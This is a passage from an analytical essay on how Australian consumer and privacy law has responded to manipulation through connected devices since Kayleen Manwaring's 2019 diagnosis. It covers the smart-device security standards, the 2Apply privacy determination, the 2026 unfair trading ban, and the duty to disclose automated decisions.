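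Australian law already protects people from some sales techniques. The rules on door-to-door selling limit when salespeople can visit and give customers ten days to cancel. These rules apply to honest and dishonest salespeople alike, so they avoid the problem of defining manipulation. Manwaring takes this as proof that the law has accepted that people's capacity for rational choice is limited. The rules also cover telephone sales, but not sales through devices.

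Jake An, a marketing researcher at UNSW, gave BusinessThink a more favourable account of targeted advertising. He cited a meta-analysis of 114 papers, which found that it had a large effect on consumer behaviour, and other research in which consumers responded well to it. This supports Manwaring's claim that targeting works, but is weak evidence about whether targeting does harm, since an advertisement can succeed by showing people something they want. In a 2018 Consumer Policy Research Centre survey of 1,004 Australian consumers, however, 27% saw a benefit in companies using their data to customise content, while 52% found it unacceptable for companies to monitor their online behaviour for targeted advertising.

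There was much less evidence about connected objects because most known examples came from ordinary online shopping, as Manwaring and Hall admitted. Chemist Warehouse, an Australian pharmacy chain, was only "considering" sensors that would track where customers lingered and what they picked up. A doll called My Friend Cayla came closer to Manwaring's scenario. The Norwegian Consumer Council found that it recorded what children said to it and spoke phrases endorsing commercial products, such as Disney films. However, the phrases were standard, so the advertising was not targeted at individual children.

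### Secrecy as a new harm

Corporate secrecy may be one reason for the lack of evidence. Firms have little incentive to reveal which weaknesses they look for in customers, and telling customers could make the techniques less effective. Some social media sites explain why a user is seeing a particular advertisement, but researchers found these explanations incomplete and misleading. Someone who has fallen for a manipulative offer may feel only buyer's remorse and blame herself. In her conference paper, Manwaring classes this lack of transparency as a new harm and warns of "a mass inability to know our own minds". Overall, she finds that the law was uncertain and under-inclusive, and that it did not address this new harm.

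Secrecy fits awkwardly into that category. Businesses have always kept their marketing methods secret, and Jessica overpays for the flowers whether or not she finds out why. Secrecy mainly stops her from complaining and the regulator from learning it has a case. The classification is still useful because it separates two problems that need different remedies. Even if Parliament defined unconscionable conduct perfectly, consumers would still not know when a firm had manipulated them. But secrecy also makes Manwaring's argument hard to test, because evidence would be scarce whether manipulation was rare or common and well hidden.

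Manwaring did not want to leave the matter to test cases. They are slow, and judges had sometimes cited "normal business practice" as a reason not to find conduct unconscionable, so firms could end up defending a practice because it had gone unchallenged long enough to become normal. She thought a general ban on unfair conduct, like those in the United States and the European Union, would be effective only if it came with principles for deciding what counts as unfair. She doubted that more notices to consumers would help, and thought it might be more useful to make firms disclose their practices to regulators, in confidence if necessary.

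## How the diagnosis has fared since 2019

Like Manwaring, the ACCC found gaps in Australian consumer law. In June 2019 it finished its Digital Platforms Inquiry, a study of the large online platforms. Thompson, Hick and colleagues (2026) recall in *Australia's new unfair trading practices regime*, a guide from the law firm Allens, that the inquiry found harmful conduct that did not "neatly fit under existing consumer laws". For example, companies were changing their terms without reasonable notice and obtaining consent through very long documents that customers could only accept or reject as a whole. Owners of connected devices also face both problems.

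The inquiry eventually led to a ban on unfair trading practices, which Parliament passed in July 2026 and takes effect in July 2027. In the meantime, Australia set security standards for smart devices and amended its privacy law. Manwaring contributed to the debate through submissions to government and extended her research to insurance and repair.

### Insurers and outside data

In 2021 and 2022 Manwaring and Zofia Bednarz, another legal scholar, published a series of articles and chapters on insurers' use of "extrinsic" data, meaning data from outside sources. The publications that UNSW lists include one on good faith in consumer insurance contracts and another on whether the Corporations Act could help with the problems this use creates. Customers who fill in an application form know what the insurer asked, but they may not know what it has learned about them from outside data or whether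 that information is correct.

Companies can also now target very small groups of consumers without knowing who the members are. The Privacy Act may not cover this practice because it protects only personal information. In December 2025, Bednarz and Manwaring gave a conference talk on how non-personal data could harm consumers.

### What Manwaring asked for

By 2022 the ACCC was concerned about "dark patterns", designs that confuse or pressure people into choices they would not otherwise make. Most known examples were on screens. UNSW Allens Hub's *Submission on ACCC Digital Platform Services Inquiry* (2022), which draws heavily on Manwaring's research, warned that rules written for screens could miss connected devices. A bill before the US Congress would have restricted manipulative "user interfaces", wording that might cover a website menu but miss a device that times its messages by the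 user's location, the people nearby or a blood sugar reading. Salil's doughnut alert is this kind of manipulation, because the message was simple and accurate and only its timing exploited him.

The Hub, a research centre on technology and law, also expanded on Manwaring's idea of confidential disclosure to regulators. Firms would report what data they used, what they inferred from it and what their behavioural research had found. The US bill would have required platforms to disclose their research to users and the public, but the Hub doubted that consumers could do much with the information. It also worried that platform-funded review boards would become "ethics-washing".

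Treasury began consulting on a ban on unfair trading in August 2023. Manwaring responded in UNSW Allens Hub's *Protecting consumers from unfair trading practices* (2023), a joint submission in which each researcher answered separately. She supported a general ban but thought it might not be enough by itself. General wording leaves businesses and consumers without guidance until a court rules, and judges who stretch old principles to cover new conduct may distort them. She thought the law on unconscionable conduct was the best example of such distortion. Detailed rules give better guidance but go out of date.

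She proposed combining the two. Parliament would pass a general ban with a list of unfair practices, and regulators could update the list and halt a new practice while they reviewed it. Funded panels would assess new technologies, and companies would have to disclose their practices. She and a co-author, Mark Brady, also wanted penalties for directors and others knowingly involved in serious and repeated cases.

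Manwaring considered very broad prohibitions on digital manipulation "both unrealistic and likely unwarranted". She asked whether personalised pricing, targeting known weaknesses or creating new ones did the most harm. She thought the most urgent cases involved vulnerable groups such as children and people with addictions. These priorities are sensible, but they do not settle how to distinguish manipulation from persuasion.

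### Repairing smart devices

Manwaring then wrote about the right to repair, which the Productivity Commission, the Australian government's economic advisory body, had examined in an inquiry. She published an article on smart devices and repair in 2024 and a book chapter, *Repairing the Third Wave of Computing*, in 2025. In the chapter she argues that the commission's recommendations would strengthen the right to repair but leave significant gaps in promoting sustainable consumption. She wants stronger rights for independent repairers, including businesses, individuals and community groups.

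Her emphasis had changed since 2019. She and Hall had mentioned electronic waste, but they treated repair mainly as a question of what owners could do with their property and whom they could hire. The environmental argument gives the public a reason to care about repair even when an owner would happily buy a new device, but it is less useful to someone who mainly objects to the manufacturer's prices.

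### Minimum security for smart devices

The first Australian rules written specifically for connected consumer devices started on 4 March 2026. According to the Department of Home Affairs' *Security Standards for Smart Devices*, manufacturers now have three main duties:

- They may not use universal default passwords. Each product must have its own password, or the user must set one.
- They must publish a way to report security problems and give updates on how they are resolving them.
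- They must publish how long the device will receive security updates, including an end date.

These duties address the flaws that let strangers access baby monitors and use household cameras to attack other people's systems. Suppliers must also provide a statement of compliance with each product. The rules apply only to devices made on or after 4 March 2026, so shops can still sell older stock and people can keep using what they have.

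The new standards exclude computers, smartphones, road vehicles and therapeutic goods, according to the Department of Home Affairs' factsheet *Security standards for smart devices*. The last two exclusions are more surprising because connected cars and insulin pumps were among Manwaring's main examples of devices that could injure people if hacked, though separate legislation covers both.

The duty to publish an end date partly addresses the problem of abandoned products, because buyers can now compare how long two smart locks will get security updates. But the department describes no minimum period, and a company could keep its promise on updates and still shut down the server that the lock needs. The published date could also hurt the buyer if a seller argues that the ACL guarantee doesn't apply because the seller disclosed the short support period in advance.

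The department prefers to first encourage a company to comply. If that fails, it can issue a compliance notice, then a stop notice and then a recall notice. If the company ignores the recall, the department may publish the company's name and the product's risks. The factsheet mentions no fines. A recall could still be expensive for a large manufacturer, but publicity may not worry a small overseas seller that can change its brand name.

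### The 2Apply determination

An important Australian decision on manipulative design concerned a rental application website rather than a connected object. On 1 April 2026 the Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, ruled against IRE, which runs the website, 2Apply. It had processed more than 8.5 million applications. Kind (2026), in *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into IRE Pty Ltd (Privacy)*, found that the company had breached the Privacy Act by collecting information it did not reasonably need, such as applicants' gender and bankruptcy status and their dependants' names and ages. She also found that it had collected information by unfair means.

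In finding that the data was collected unfairly, Kind considered the website's "online choice architecture", meaning how it presents information and structures choices. She had not done this before when deciding whether a company had collected data fairly. Applicants read on the form that providing the requested documents would help speed up their application. If they left some out, they saw a warning that this might affect whether they were considered suitable tenants. Kind accepted that these statements were "not necessarily untrue or misleading", but found that they pressured people into giving more information than they otherwise would. Applicants also had to accept direct marketing to apply, although they could unsubscribe later.

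This reasoning avoids the difficulty that Manwaring found in the law on misleading conduct, which the courts had applied only to factual errors. An applicant who fully understood the form could still have been treated unfairly. UNSW lists a 2026 article by Manwaring, "Architects of Choice", on what the determination means for digital consumer manipulation.

It is unclear how far the reasoning extends, because Kind relied on several circumstances together, including a shortage of rental homes, excessive data collection and security risks. Applicants could not choose which website an agent used, and housing is an essential need. A person choosing a voice assistant is freer to refuse than these applicants were. Someone who depends on a connected insulin pump is closer to their position, since going without may not be realistic. The finding also concerned how a company collected data, whereas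 most of what happened to Jessica and Salil concerned how companies used it.

Kind ordered the company to stop collecting ten types of information within 60 days and to pay for an independent review of its practices, but she did not fine it. The Act still exempted some small businesses, a gap that Manwaring and Hall had criticised, so Kind had to establish that the company was not exempt before she could apply it. Przhedetsky (2026) called the determination a landmark but argued that renters needed further legislation.

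### The ban on unfair trading

Parliament passed the unfair trading ban on 2 July 2026, after consultations in 2023, 2024 and 2026. It will become section 28B of the ACL on 1 July 2027. The Parliamentary Library's *Competition and Consumer Amendment (Unfair Trading Practices) Bill 2026* (2026), a briefing for members of parliament, sets out the test. A business must not manipulate a consumer, or unreasonably distort the environment in which they make a decision, if this causes or is likely to cause detriment. The detriment need not be financial and can include wasted time. Parliament passed the bill unchanged, according to Mallesons' *New ACL obligations* (2026).

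The government's explanatory memorandum describes manipulation as wrongful interference that changes a person's behaviour against their interests. The business need not have been dishonest, so Salil would not have to show that the doughnut alert misled him. He could also argue that harm to his health was a detriment. This improves on the law Manwaring analysed in 2018.

He would still have to show that the interference was wrongful. According to the memorandum, the ban is not intended to cover "legitimate, reasonable or generally accepted marketing or sales practices". Manwaring warned about similar reasoning in the unconscionable conduct cases, where judges sometimes excused conduct as normal business practice. If most advertisers time their offers using personal data, a company could argue that the practice is generally accepted. Judges may reject that argument, but consumers will not know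 until someone brings a case.

The new law contains about half of what Manwaring proposed. It bans unfair practices in general and lists examples, including pressuring consumers through the design of a digital interface and failing to disclose important information. However, the regulation-making powers that the Parliamentary Library describes in its briefing are for charges and subscriptions, and do not let a regulator update the list. The Library also mentions no technology panels, power to halt a practice for review or routine disclosure to regulators. The minister must arrange a review within two years of the start date, which may be too slow if marketing techniques change every few months.

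Several of the harms she identified may remain outside the ban:

- **Personalised prices.** The law has no specific rule on them, although Senator Fatima Payman had campaigned for a ban on prices based on browsing history or device type. Jessica's expensive flowers would be unlawful only if the pricing met the general test.
- **Lenders and insurers.** Treasury's *Unfair trading tricks and traps to be banned* (2026) describes continuing talks about aligning protections in financial services. A borrower whose lender disables her car, or a driver who pays more to avoid monitoring, may therefore get little help.
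- **Business customers.** The general ban does not protect people buying in the course of a business, such as farmers who want to repair their tractors. The government is consulting on extending it to small businesses.
- **Problems after the sale.** Consumer groups complained that the draft concentrated on the sales process and neglected what happens during ownership. The final list does include obstructing a customer's legal rights, which could cover a company that makes refunds too difficult.

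A company that breaks the ban faces a maximum penalty of $100 million or three times the benefit it gained, whichever is greater. If a court cannot calculate the benefit, it uses 30% of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach. Individuals face up to $2.5 million, and a court can disqualify them from managing corporations. These penalties are large enough to matter to a multinational company, which was one of Manwaring's concerns in 2023.

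### Disclosing automated decisions

A separate reform requires organisations to disclose automated decisions. The Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act became law on 10 December 2024, and this duty starts on 10 December 2026. It applies to organisations covered by the Privacy Act that use personal information in computer programs to make decisions that could significantly affect people's rights or interests. Their privacy policies must describe the kinds of information the programs use and the kinds of decisions involved, as Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* explains. The duty may apply even when a person makes the final decision, according to HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes*.

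This could help people whose insurer charges them more because of data from a device. They might learn that the insurer uses driving records to set premiums, but not necessarily why their own premium rose or whether a faulty sensor was to blame, because the policy has to describe only kinds of decisions. It is less clear whether the duty covers targeted advertising. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), classed a discriminatory job advertisement as an "edge case" in its *ADM Issues Paper* (2026). A discount on wrinkle cream seems even less likely to count as a significant decision.

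The government has also chosen a form of disclosure that Manwaring has little confidence in. Published policies could still help journalists, researchers and regulators discover what companies do, even if not every customer reads them.

Enforcement has become stricter since 2019. A privacy policy that lacks required content can bring penalties of up to $66,000, even if nobody has complained or suffered harm (Neely 2026, *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure*). On 3 December 2026 the regulator announced its first infringement and compliance notices under its new powers.

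### Whether new law was needed

Some lawyers doubt that the unfair trading ban was necessary. A committee of the Law Council of Australia argued that the consultations had not conclusively shown a gap in the ACL, and suggested that official guidance might be enough. The ACCC had already taken action under the existing law over hidden fees and subscriptions. In September 2025, for example, it sued JustAnswer, alleging that customers thought they were paying a single $2 fee when they were signing up for a monthly subscription.

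These cases support what the committee said about hidden fees. They are weaker evidence about manipulation, because the customers allegedly misunderstood a price or how to cancel, whereas Salil had no such misunderstanding.

The 2Apply determination is better evidence for relying on general rules. Kind applied the ordinary word "fair" to a new kind of website design, and Parliament did not have to define dark patterns first. But the website had been generally available since March 2020, and the determination came six years later. Manwaring objected to waiting for test cases partly because of such delays. Judges and regulators may reach a good answer only after millions of people have handed over their data.

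The Australian Industry Group, which represents businesses, warned that companies could not be sure what "manipulation" meant in the new ban and might give up legitimate marketing. Manwaring made a similar complaint about unconscionable conduct. The new ban could have the same problem unless the ACCC's guidance or early court decisions make its limits clear.

A book chapter, *Adapting Consumer Law to New Technologies* (2025), sets out a way to decide such questions. A legislature would first identify the precise challenge that a technology poses, since some new uses need no legal change and existing law does not cover others. It would then compare adjusting existing rules, creating similar rules for the new setting, and regulating in a new way, perhaps through the technology itself. The mix it chooses should not weaken consumer protection.

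A lender that stops cars by phone is a useful test of whether connected objects need a general law. Parliament could extend the existing rules on repossession to cover remote disablement, or write a new rule requiring notice and a chance to dispute the debt. It could also require the device to allow emergency journeys, which would help the mother with an asthmatic child more quickly than any court could. Parliament could do all three without passing a law about connected objects in general.

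Manwaring's approach is very similar. She also starts with the particular harm and accepts that existing law will sometimes be adequate. But she is more doubtful that general rules can adapt by themselves, so she puts more weight on keeping rules up to date and forcing companies to disclose what they do. Australia has adopted less of this advice than of her other recommendations.

| Harm group | Main protections in December 2026 | Remaining gap |
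|---|---|---|
| Imperfection | Security standards for most smart devices made from 4 March 2026; ACL guarantees | Older devices, cars and medical devices are outside the standards, which also do not cover inaccurate sensors |
| Provider control and lack of support | Makers must publish how long security updates will last; ACL guarantees | No minimum support period in the standards; remote disablement and repair locks remain largely unaddressed by the reforms |
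| Value taken after supply | Privacy Act limits on unnecessary or unfair data collection | Exempt small businesses, and data that is not personal information |
| Complexity | ACL rules; from July 2027, a ban that can cover confusing or overwhelming information | Consumers may still be unable to tell which firm in the provider network is at fault |
| Reduced choice | Disclosure of automated decisions from 10 December 2026; unfair trading ban from July 2027 | No specific rule on personalised prices, no individual explanations under the disclosure duty, and uncertain protection in financial services |
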